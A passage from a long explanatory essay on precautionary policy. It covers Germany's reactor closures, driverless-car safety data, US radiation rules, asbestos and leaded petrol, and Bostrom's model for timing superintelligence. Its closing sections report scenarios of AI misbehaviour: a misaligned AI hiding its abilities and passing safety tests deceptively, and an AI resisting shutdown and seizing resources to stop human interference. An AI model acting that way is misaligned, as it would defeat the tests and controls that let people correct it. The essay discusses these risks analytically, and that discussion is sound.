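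Nobody can identify the 1,100 people. The number is an estimate that combines the extra pollution with studies of how pollution affects death rates, and both steps could be wrong. But the evidence that coal smoke kills is very strong, and the deaths would be unimportant only if the estimate were far too high. At 1,100 deaths a year, the phase-out would take less than four years to match the 4,000 eventual deaths that UN agencies projected in 2005 among the people most exposed to Chernobyl's radiation, and about 15 years to match a higher projection of 16,000 cancer deaths across Europe.

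### What the closures might have prevented

The main reason to close a reactor is the chance of a rare but enormous accident. Jarvis and colleagues think policymakers would have to overestimate this danger greatly to find the German phase-out worthwhile. A rough calculation agrees. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 14,000 reactor-years in total, with two accidents that released large amounts of radiation, at Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, the ten or so reactors that Germany closed by 2017 would have had one such accident in about 700 years. To justify the cost of the phase-out, the accident would have had to cost

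€3–8 billion × 700 = €2.1–5.6 trillion

In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of Fukushima at 21.5 trillion yen, then about €175 billion. So a German accident would have had to cost between 12 and 32 times as much.

A trillion-euro nuclear accident could have been several times likelier than the record suggests. Two accidents are a tiny sample, and the wind blew most of Fukushima's fallout over the Pacific, whereas winds over Germany could have carried it across crowded cities. As with other fat-tailed risks, the worst accident so far is a poor guide to the worst one possible. Someone who believed the risk was that high could reasonably have judged Germany's phase-out worth its cost. But it would have made sense to close coal plants first and keep the reactors until cleaner power could replace them.

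Nuclear waste is a weaker reason to close working reactors. It stays dangerous for many thousands of years, but Germany already had decades' worth of waste to bury, and closing reactors early only avoided adding more. The spread of nuclear weapons is a serious worry when a new country learns to enrich uranium or separate plutonium, but it is hardly a reason to close reactors in Germany. In Japan, closing reactors may even have slightly increased that risk, because the country owned tens of tonnes of separated plutonium that it had planned to burn as fuel.

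Defenders of the phase-out say that renewable energy filled the gap, and Germany's yearly output from renewables did grow by roughly 110 terawatt-hours between 2010 and 2017, while nuclear output fell by about 65. But if the reactors had kept running, the same wind turbines and solar panels could have replaced coal. Renewables count in favor of the phase-out only if Germans built them faster because the reactors were closing. That may have happened to some extent, since investors knew the country would need the power. Japan could not have built enough wind and solar power in 14 months to replace over 30 percent of its electricity.

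As a grid gets cleaner, closing a reactor does less harm, so the German estimates don't apply to a country that burns no coal.

### RAND's forecast for imperfect cars

The alternative to a driverless car is a human driver. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016, mostly in crashes involving human error. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organization, compare allowing driverless cars to be sold once they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are nearly perfect.

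RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 futures that Kalra and Groves modeled:

| | Introduce early | Wait for near-perfection |
|---|---|---|
| First sales | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at first, compared with human drivers | 10% better | About 90% better |
| Year they drive 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

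In the early scenario, the cars improve with experience on the road and are about 90 percent safer than human drivers by 2035. The model tracks yearly road deaths, the share of miles the new cars drive, and how much safer they are. If yearly deaths stayed at 37,000, cars that drove 1 percent of all miles and were 10 percent safer would save 37 lives a year. Cars that drove 80 percent of miles and were 90 percent safer would save about 26,600. The first cars therefore save few lives directly, and the early policy saves more lives mainly because much safer cars come into wide use sooner.

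Introducing the cars early saved more lives in the long run in every future that Kalra and Groves tried. In the short run it did so in "nearly all conditions", according to a passage in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives*. Kalra also warned that a public backlash against one crash could halt the whole industry and cost the most lives of all, so she favored a standard somewhere between the two. (Her husband ran a driverless-vehicle company at the time. RAND says that neither he nor his employers influenced the report.)

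The forecast now looks wrong about how the cars would improve. Nobody could buy a driverless car in 2020, but Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, opened a small taxi service in Phoenix. A study of its first 7.1 million driverless miles found 55 percent fewer crashes than human drivers had. So large gains in safety didn't require millions of barely adequate cars on the road. But the forecast's warning about delay still applies, because the cars are now much more than 10 percent safer.

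### What the crash data show

By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It publishes these crash rates per million miles:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
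| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

Waymo's crash data come from reports that federal law requires. For the human benchmark, its researchers used police reports and mileage from the same areas, excluding freeways. They gave more weight to the neighborhoods where Waymo drives most, because busy streets have more crashes. They also raised the human injury rate to account for the 32 percent of injury crashes that are never reported to police. Without the last adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.6 rather than 3.77, and Waymo's rate would be 74 percent below it rather than 82 percent.

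In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) independently compared the crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. They read reports of 977 incidents involving several companies' cars from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower. Allowing for the margin of error, the reduction was between 60 and 75 percent. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower.

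The choice of human benchmark matters a lot in some places. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found a human rate of 1.27. They covered the wider urban area and did not adjust for unreported crashes. Waymo's San Francisco rate of 0.67 is still 47 percent below the lower benchmark. In Austin, the IIHS study found that Waymo's overall crash rate was 3 percent higher than that of human drivers, but this was based on very few miles.

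Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. This can't explain the whole difference, because airbags go off in empty cars too, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes.

The average driver may also be the wrong comparison. Without a robotaxi, many passengers would call a human taxi driver, who is probably sober and may be safer than average. Waymo says there are no public data good enough to test this. Other passengers would have driven drunk, and some would have taken a bus, which is safer than a car. Robotaxis also drive extra miles between passengers. But their injury rate is 82 percent lower, so injuries would rise only if they drove more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced.

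Raw crash counts can make driverless cars look more dangerous than they are. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, while its crash rate per mile fell.

This evidence doesn't show how safe other companies' cars are. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that companies must report their crashes but not their mileage, and that only Waymo publishes both. Requiring them all to publish their mileage would cost little and would let regulators see which fleets to worry about.

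### Too few miles to judge deaths

Human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles. At that rate, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would have brought

(4,895 / 222 billion) × 271.3 million ≈ 6 fatal crashes.

Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, so at most about three were fatal, unless police records are missing. That is encouraging, but cars as deadly as human drivers would have a record at least this good about 15 percent of the time by luck. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to compare deaths. It also cites its own simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. Simulations by the manufacturer are weak evidence, but the drop in serious injuries on actual roads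 makes a drop in deaths likely.

### The crashes that stopped fleets

In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was looking at her phone. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, which was owned by General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her as it pulled over. Both companies' driverless car programs have since ended.

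California suspended Cruise's permits that month, partly because officials said the company had not told them about the dragging. This was a good reason, because regulators depend on companies to report their own crashes, and if a company hides one, the rest of its safety record can't be trusted. No one can say whether the suspension also prevented injuries, because Cruise's passengers went back to human drivers and the company never published enough mileage data to compare its cars with them.

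California still requires permits for driverless cars, and Texas passed a law in 2025 that requires state authorization. Federal regulators have required crash reports since 2021, though in June 2025 they stopped requiring them for many minor incidents. In 2026 federal investigators opened an inquiry after a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near a school, causing minor injuries.

The head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road-safety officials, complained in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. He has a point. By Waymo's figures, a ban would lead to roughly three more injury crashes for every million miles driven by humans instead. A benchmark less favorable to Waymo would give a smaller number, but a regulator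 who demands perfection ignores these crashes altogether.

### Which mistakes can be undone

Driverless cars are easier to allow on trial than reactors because officials can stop a fleet within a day and the company can repair it. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its cars illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin. An earlier update had not fully fixed the problem, since the school district reported more violations after it. Because the cars share software, one fault can affect all of them at once, and a hacker might be able to exploit it. But one update can also correct thousands of cars, whereas human drivers have to learn to stop for school buses individually.

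A reactor accident can't be undone, which is a reason for strict safety rules. But closing a reactor can be nearly as permanent, because the staff leave and crews demolish the plant. The usual argument for precaution, that it keeps options open, is then an argument against closure. A government that is unsure can stop its reactors and maintain them while engineers look for faults. That is expensive, and people may die in the meantime, as they did in Japan. But Japan began restarting its reactors in 2015, whereas Germany has been dismantling its reactors.

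## Whether institutions err towards caution or towards risk

Critics of precaution think that Germany's early reactor closures are typical of the mistakes governments make. Supporters think the typical mistake is to leave something like asbestos on sale for decades. Both sides also have theories about who gets blamed, who pays and who holds the information.

### Blame and inaction

Journalists can interview the victims of a dangerous product that a regulator approved, but if she delays a useful one, as drug regulators sometimes do, the people it would have helped seldom find out. Suppose she therefore counts a lost benefit at a tenth of its value. For a product with a benefit of 10 and a possible harm of 100, the earlier formula, B / (B + H), justifies a ban once the chance of harm passes about 9 percent. She would ban it once the chance passes 1 / (1 + 100), or about 1 percent.

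Psychologists have found a similar pattern in people who have no career to protect. Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm from acting as worse than equal or greater harm from doing nothing. Baron and Ritov (1994), in *Reference points and omission bias*, describe a 1990 experiment in which they asked people to imagine that flu would kill 10 in every 10,000 children, and that a vaccine would prevent the flu but kill some children. Any vaccine that killed fewer than 10 would save lives, but most people set their limit for vaccine deaths well below 9. The average limit among these people was about 5, and some would accept no vaccine deaths.

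The choices were hypothetical, but another study found that mothers who showed this bias were more likely to resist a real vaccine. Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, question whether the vaccination studies show a bias at all.

Probability neglect is the tendency to react to how bad an outcome would be and largely ignore how likely it is. In 2001 Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked students what they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock. Students would typically pay $7 to avoid a 1 percent chance of a shock and only $10 to avoid a 99 percent chance. To avoid the same chances of losing $20, they would typically pay $1 and $18. If voters feel about radiation or cancer as these students felt about shocks, a politician gains far more by promising to eliminate a large risk than by reducing it to a small one.

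Omission bias favors inaction, though, which can lead to too much caution or too much risk, depending on what the law allows by default. A new drug stays off the market until officials approve it, whereas the American chemicals law that Sachs criticized let a chemical stay on sale until officials acted.

Fear of blame can also make officials do too much. In early 1976 a new flu virus infected 12 soldiers at an American army base, and one died. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, saying "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution". The epidemic never came. Officials stopped the program after vaccinating about 40 million people, because the vaccine seemed to cause a rare nerve disease.

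### How radiation rules became stricter in practice

American radiation rules are based on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that the chance of cancer rises in proportion to the dose, however small. A common estimate is that each rem, a unit of dose, adds 0.05 percentage points to a person's chance of dying of cancer. Workers at nuclear sites may receive up to 5 rem a year, which would add about 0.25 percentage points.

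Sites must also keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable", a duty known as ALARA. The word "reasonably" is supposed to tell them when to stop. If the value of a statistical life is $10 million, preventing one rem is worth

0.0005 × $10 million = $5,000

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a similar figure, about $5,200 per rem. But in its July 2026 proposal, *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, the agency concedes that people have largely forgotten the stopping point for dose reduction. Many companies spend far more than the official figure. They have come to assume that they should use any method that reduces a dose, partly because they fear enforcement. An inspector can fault a company for doing too little but has no reason to fault it for spending too much.

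The NRC has also been slow to tighten its rules. Around 1990 the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent scientific body, cut its recommended limit for workers from 5 rem a year to an average of 2. The NRC kept its limit at 5. Its staff began work in 2002 on aligning its rules more closely with international advice, but most commenters in 2014 doubted that the benefits justified the cost, and the agency dropped the project in 2016. In 2021 it rejected three petitions to abandon the linear model. The American limit is therefore laxer than the international one, but practice below the limit is often stricter than the agency's own figures justify, which looks more like inertia than a consistent preference for safety.

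In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to reconsider both the linear model and ALARA. The order said the current model lacked a "sound scientific basis", according to the American Institute of Physics. The commission disagreed, finding no better model and no scientific support for a fixed dose below which radiation is harmless. It proposed keeping the linear model and dropping ALARA. Sites would instead have to take set precautions that become stricter as doses approach the limits.

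Ho Nieh, the commission's chairman, says the limits themselves are not changing (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power*). But the proposal would let sites apply for higher public limits case by case, and let some workers exceed an annual limit if their doses over several years stay low enough. The Energy Department has already dropped ALARA from its own rules. AIP reported that the commission's final rules were due in November 2026, but the radiation rule had apparently not appeared by the start of December.

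### What radiation scientists say

Most radiation scientists accept the linear model as the best available guide, without claiming that it is proven at very low doses. The ICRP describes the support from human studies as "considerable, although not decisive". Small increases in risk are hard to detect because about 20 percent of Americans die of solid cancers even without the added exposure. To have a good chance of detecting an extra 0.05 percentage points from a dose of one rem, researchers would need to follow about 10 million exposed people, and as many unexposed people, for their whole lives.

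In 2023 David Richardson and colleagues reported on about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States who had received repeated small doses of radiation. Deaths from solid cancers rose by about 52 percent per 100 rem, which would be roughly 1 percent for someone who received 2 rem over a career. A 2020 analysis that the NRC cites concluded that any safe threshold would be no higher than 1 rem. The NRC said in 2021 that no major scientific advisory body supports basing rules on the minority view that small doses are beneficial.

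Scientists who accept the linear model can still disagree about ALARA, because they also have to judge how much to spend on preventing a very small risk. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* opposes dropping ALARA. In the American Nuclear Society's *Katy Huff on the impact of loosening radiation regulations* (2026), the nuclear engineer Katy Huff argues that weakening the rules without new evidence won't speed up nuclear power.

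The commission's own estimate partly supports her. The commission expects the change to save industry about $9.5 million a year. Even if all of that went to the country's 94 power reactors, they would save an average of only about $100,000 each. The estimate leaves out gains that the agency could not quantify, such as quicker design of new reactors, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that ALARA is a major reason why nuclear power is expensive.

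The World Nuclear Association, which represents the industry, calls it a "double standard" that governments regulate tiny planned doses but ignore those from food and airline flights, according to World Nuclear News' *New approach to very low radiation doses needed, says nuclear industry* (2026). The complaint is fair where money is spent on trivial doses, but treating two equal doses differently is sensible if one is much cheaper to prevent. The commission could have kept ALARA and told inspectors not to require reductions that cost more than $5,200 per rem. It decided against only clarifying ALARA because it thought the old habits would return. That may be true, but without ALARA a site might have no duty to make a reduction that costs only $500 per rem.

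### Asbestos and leaded petrol

A company's incentives are roughly the reverse of the timid regulator's. Suppose the same product has a benefit of 10 and a possible harm of 100. If the company keeps the whole benefit and expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm, it will want to sell unless the chance of harm is above 10 / (10 + 10), or 50 percent. It also has good reason to lobby. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the economist George Stigler's argument that firms with a lot at stake put more effort into shaping rules than a public whose losses are thinly spread.

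The European Environment Agency, an EU body, has collected many cases of too little caution in two volumes, the first published in 2001 and the second, *Late lessons from early warnings*, in 2013. In some of the later cases, according to PreventionWeb, companies hid or ignored evidence of risk, and scientists played it down under pressure. The agency's chapter *More or less precaution?* also blames some of the delay on scientists who, without being dishonest, wait for very strong evidence before they accept that something causes harm.

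Asbestos shows how long institutions can err towards risk. A British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, warned about the dust in 1898. By 1918 some North American insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers. Insurers had reason to take the danger seriously because they would lose money if the workers died young, whereas manufacturers had reason to keep quiet. In 1935 the president of one American asbestos company wrote to another firm that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". Britain didn't ban the last common type of asbestos until 1999.

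The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. The 2001 volume quotes an estimate that a ban in 1965, when the link between asbestos and a cancer of the lining of the lungs was plausible but unproven, would have meant about 34,000 fewer victims.

Leaded petrol, which has a chapter in the second volume, shows what happens when an industry controls the research. In 1921 engineers at General Motors found that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. Ethanol worked too, but promised much less profit. Several workers died of lead poisoning at a New Jersey plant in 1924. A government committee then found no good grounds for a ban and called for more research, which the government didn't fund. Robert Kehoe, whose work the industry paid for, was the leading expert for about four decades. He insisted that critics prove harm, but few of them had the money to do the research.

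The United States began phasing out lead in petrol in the 1970s, and the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by 37 percent between 1976 and 1980. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021. Governments did not need a speculative forecast to act sooner, because people had known for centuries that lead was poisonous.

These cases show how companies and governments came to ignore warnings. They can't show that too little caution is the more common mistake, because the agency looked for cases in which people had ignored warnings. Its editors did invite industry representatives to submit examples of needless precaution for the first volume, but received none they considered suitable.

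### Counting false alarms

For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched for such examples themselves. They interviewed experts and searched the literature, including books by Wildavsky and other critics of regulation, and listed 88 alleged cases. To count as a false positive, a case had to meet two conditions:

- Regulators suspected a risk and took measures against it, such as a ban, a restriction or a compulsory label.
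- Later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67 percent or more, that the suspected risk did not exist.

They relied on reviews by international bodies where they could, then on national reviews, and otherwise on published studies. Only four cases passed:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
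| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would raise another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The four false positives were warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, American reluctance to allow irradiated food, the swine flu vaccinations, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned. Only the first two restricted a product. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives.

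The review does discredit many of the critics' examples. Critics who list acid rain and the destruction of the ozone layer as imaginary dangers are poor guides to overregulation. But the review's criteria also keep the count of false positives low. A restriction on a tiny but real risk can't be a false positive, even if it is very expensive or drives people to something worse. For example, some of the nuclear closures probably restricted a technology worth its risks, but Hansen and Tickner put nuclear power in another category because it has several kinds of risk.

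The 32 undecided cases matter even more. If regulators had acted in half of them and those products turned out to be harmless, the count would rise from 4 to 20. Hansen and Tickner mention that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had placed only one substance in its category for substances that probably don't cause cancer. Few restricted products are likely to meet that kind of standard.

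The review's main weakness is that a harmless product is rarely shown to be harmless once regulators ban it, because its maker has little reason to pay for more research. Saccharin was an exception. The FDA proposed to ban it in 1977 after it caused bladder cancer in rats, but Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label instead. Americans kept eating saccharin, and scientists who continued to study it eventually learned that the mechanism in rats didn't apply to people. Cyclamate, another sweetener, has been banned in the United States since 1969. Hansen and Tickner list it as undecided, although many other countries allow it.

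They also suggest that officials can catch overregulation quickly, but in their own examples correction took years. The FDA withdrew permission for irradiated bacon in 1968 and did not approve irradiated spices until 1983. Saccharin carried its warning until 2000. The true number of false positives is therefore unknown, and the count of four is closer to a minimum than an estimate.

### What predicts the mistake

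Neither side has shown that institutions in general lean one way, but some features of an institution make it more likely to err in one direction. The legal default is probably the most important, because a slow or understaffed agency will restrict too much if products need approval, and allow too much if officials have to prove harm first.

Institutions also tend to be more cautious about harms that people can easily trace to them. When a drug kills patients within days, its regulator has reason to fear the next mistake. Asbestos took decades to kill, and by then the officials and managers responsible had usually retired. An agency that answers for only one danger will tend to take too many precautions against it. The NRC, for instance, answers for radiation but not for the smoke people breathe when coal plants replace a reactor.

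The net effect of lobbying is harder to predict. A profitable industry can usually defeat a rule that would help millions of people a little. But future patients and companies that don't exist yet can't lobby, and established firms may welcome strict rules that keep new rivals out. Institutions are therefore likely to leave harmful products on sale too long when their makers are rich, and to delay useful products that have no powerful backer.

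### Review dates and expiry clauses

Hansen and Tickner want officials to build re-evaluation into every decision. A review date requires someone to reconsider a rule, while an expiry clause ends the rule unless someone renews it. Expiry is the stronger remedy because officials can no longer keep a rule by doing nothing. Most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act, for example, lapsed after two years, in March 2022. This partly answers Matthew Crawford's worry that officials seldom give up emergency powers.

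Other experience with mandatory reviews is less encouraging. Colorado passed the first general "sunset" law in 1976, under which state agencies close unless legislators renew them, and dozens of states followed. The reviews took a lot of work and closed few agencies, and several states gave them up. A review also achieves little if nothing has changed since the last one. In 2021 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission considered the case against ALARA, the rule that radiation doses be kept "as low as reasonably achievable", and kept the rule. Five years later, under orders from the president, it accepted much of the same case.

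Permissions can also expire, which helps when an institution has erred towards risk. The European Union normally approves a new pesticide ingredient for no more than ten years, after which the manufacturer must justify it again with up-to-date evidence. In 2022, however, officials hadn't finished reviewing the weedkiller glyphosate by its deadline, so they extended its approval by a year.

An expiry clause changes which side benefits from delay, so it can also lead to new mistakes. Another of Trump's 2025 orders tells several energy regulators, including the NRC, to put expiry dates in many of their rules. If an agency is too busy to renew a good safety rule, the public loses the protection even though no one decided it was unnecessary.

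Policymakers should decide whether a ban or a permission expires by considering which mistake would be harder to notice or reverse. A ban based on weak evidence should lapse after a few years unless officials can justify it again, and they should allow supervised research in the meantime. Permission to sell a product whose harm might take decades to appear should lapse unless the maker keeps producing health data. A ban on mirror bacteria shouldn't expire automatically, since one missed renewal deadline could allow a release that nobody could undo.

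## Slowing the development of advanced AI

Unlike a ban on mirror bacteria, which would deprive people of little, a ban on advanced AI might deprive them of a great deal, because many of the researchers who fear that AI could kill everyone also expect it to cure most diseases. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work drew attention to the danger of human extinction, weighs these two possibilities in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He thinks building superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost all intellectual work, is less like Russian roulette than like "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". The condition is ordinary mortality, from which about 170,000 people die each day.

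### Where the 97 percent comes from

Suppose that people now alive have 40 years left on average. Superintelligence might lead to medicine that keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. In rich countries about 0.07 percent of healthy people of that age die each year, and at that constant rate a life would last 1 / 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once. Launching it then raises life expectancy if

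(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means that x must be below 1 − 40 / 1,400, or about 97 percent. If superintelligence would raise life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit is 1 − 40 / 60, or about 33 percent. Quality can count too. If each of those 60 years were twice as good as a year today, they would be worth 120, and the limit would rise to 67 percent.

Bostrom has since told critics that he isn't calling a 97 percent risk acceptable, and that the calculation shows only the effect on life expectancy. It also leaves out the option of launching later, when the risk may be lower.

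### How long to wait

Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but people die in the meantime. Bostrom sets the yearly death rate before launch, m₀, at 1/40 and the rate after a successful launch, m₁, at 1/1,400. Let r be the rate at which safety research shrinks the risk. From his formula for the best launch date, one can work out that people should wait until the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

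If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105, and the formula gives 19 percent. At that point another year of research would prevent about as many deaths as the delay would cause. The starting risk affects how long people wait but not the risk they accept at the end:

| Risk today | Research removes 1% of the risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
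| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| Risk at launch, after any wait | 69% | 19% | 3% | 1% |

A long delay in developing advanced AI makes sense only when the risk is high and safety research reduces it at a moderate pace. If the research is very fast, a short delay is enough, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves little.

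Discounting means giving less weight to years further in the future. It usually favors waiting, because most of the 1,400 years are far away, while an early death would come soon. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the acceptable risk in the example falls from 19 percent to 15 percent, and a world where the risk starts at 20 percent should wait 2.6 years rather than eight months. But if life after launch would also be twice as good, the acceptable risk rises to 25 percent, and the same world should launch at once. People may also value their next ten years more than ten years late in a very long life. Few would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them immediately. Allowing for this preference lengthens the waits somewhat.

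The model's assumed death rate matters more than any of these. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8 percent of the world's population. The model uses 2.5 percent because it spreads deaths evenly over time to get an average remaining life of 40 years, but most people alive today will die decades from now. With a death rate of 0.8 percent, the acceptable risk at launch falls from 19 percent to about 6 percent, and the world that starts at 20 percent risk should wait roughly a decade. So even someone who accepts Bostrom's values has reason to be much more patient than his tables suggest.

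### A brief pause near the end

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then study the system itself and use it to help with their work. He imagines very rapid progress for weeks or months, fairly fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns. On these assumptions, the best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is usually to develop the system quickly and then pause for between a few months and a few years before deploying it widely.

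Safety tests make a fixed launch date less sensible. In one version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is. Seven levels of risk, from 1 to 99 percent, are equally likely, so the average estimate starts at 50 percent. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its true risk. One pass lowers the estimate to about 20 percent, and one failure raises it to about 80 percent. The best policy is therefore to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to hold it back if it keeps failing.

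This works only if dangerous systems fail more often. The mathematician Olle Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with people's, might hide its intelligence and intentions. If it behaved well whenever it recognized a test, a long run of passes would be very little evidence that it was safe.

### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people less willing to pause later. Badly written rules could slow useful products with paperwork without addressing the real dangers. An exemption for national security would push the work towards the military. If chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, AI might leap forward afterwards, before people had a chance to get used to weaker systems. A temporary pause could also become permanent.

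How likely these problems are depends on who pauses. A company that is ahead of its rivals can use its lead to take extra precautions, and the pause ends on its own when a rival catches up. Bostrom prefers this kind, but he thinks present leads are only a few months long. A government moratorium can last longer, so it is more likely to remain in place after it is no longer needed. An international ban could stop work from moving abroad, but enforcing it might require powers that a future government could abuse. Bostrom is also open to a more limited agreement in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors check that the computers are idle.

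His list of possible failures shows that a pause needs a clear purpose, a way to check compliance, and a way to end. It can't show that a pause would do more harm than good, because he doesn't estimate how likely any of the failures is.

### Objections to the model

The most serious objection is that the model counts only people who are already alive. If everyone dies, it counts a loss of about 40 years for each of them and nothing for the generations who would have followed. Bostrom leaves those generations to future work. He has told critics that he would endorse this viewpoint only as one part of a more plausible view. He added that governments usually act on a still narrower basis, since they care little even for living people in other countries. His description of governments is fair, but it does little to justify gambling with the existence of future generations.

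In the model, even a little concern for later generations justifies a longer wait before launch. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and research removes a twentieth of the remaining risk each year. The best time to launch is then after about nine years, at a risk of 32 percent. If people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations, they could wait about 22 years and launch at 16 percent.

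A footnote in the paper says that the risk could also stand for the share of humanity expected to die. On that reading, the simple model treats a 96 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to a plan that certainly kills 96 percent of people and gives the rest 1,400 years of life, and it favors both. Most people would call the plan monstrous, although it at least leaves survivors. Bostrom has replied that the simple model ignores how gains and losses are distributed, and that deliberately killing people is different from letting a technology develop. Both points are correct and are good reasons not to use life expectancy as a guide to what people should accept.

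Other critics think the argument depends too much on the promised lifespan. Bostrom replies with the 60-year case, where the limit is still 33 percent, but that limit applies to a choice between launching now and never launching. If launching would add only 20 years and research removes a tenth of the risk each year, the best time to launch under his own timing formula is when the risk has fallen to about 6 percent, not 19. The calculation also assumes that everyone would get the new medicine, but no medicine in history has reached everyone.

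Bostrom has also been criticized for treating medical progress without superintelligence as a side issue, though his paper does consider it. If people became confident that aging would slow by 90 percent within five years, they might sensibly put off superintelligence for 50 years, since they would face no more risk of dying in that time than they now face in less than ten years. Bostrom doubts that this will happen soon, because new treatments need long trials and then have to reach billions of people. He has since agreed that progress against aging would be a good reason to wait longer, and suggested that AI short of superintelligence might bring it about, which would mean that some of AI's benefits don't require the most dangerous kind.

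In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that nobody has asked the people whose lives are at stake. He thinks most of them would not accept even a 1 percent chance of being killed by AI in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent, but not everyone, since requiring unanimity would amount to a ban. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent, though it says its analysis supports no particular policy. Although the dying haven't consented to a delay either, doctors don't operate on an unwilling patient just because the operation would raise his life expectancy, and a few companies would be imposing the risk of AI on everyone.

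### The case for a ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reach the opposite conclusion in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As Bostrom describes their proposal, nations would enforce a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it, and research into better algorithms. Their treaty would have no end date, although they seem to want people to build superintelligence eventually. They suggest a team of genetically engineered geniuses could help the world do it safely.

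Predictions of this kind draw on the theory of instrumental convergence, which Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro developed. An AI system with almost any goal would find it useful to gather resources and avoid being switched off, because both would help it reach that goal. If its goal differed from what people want, it would have reason to stop them from interfering, and a superintelligence might be able to. Nobody yet knows how to give an AI system exactly the goals its developers intend, and a mistake would be catastrophic and leave no chance to try again.

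Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, dismissed this reasoning as too theoretical in an essay that Häggström criticizes. Amodei thinks people who don't build AI every day underestimate how often neat stories about it turn out to be wrong. Häggström answers that if laboratory experience shows the theory is wrong, Amodei should explain how. Both have a point. The messiness of real systems is a good reason to doubt that disaster is nearly certain, but not to think it unlikely.

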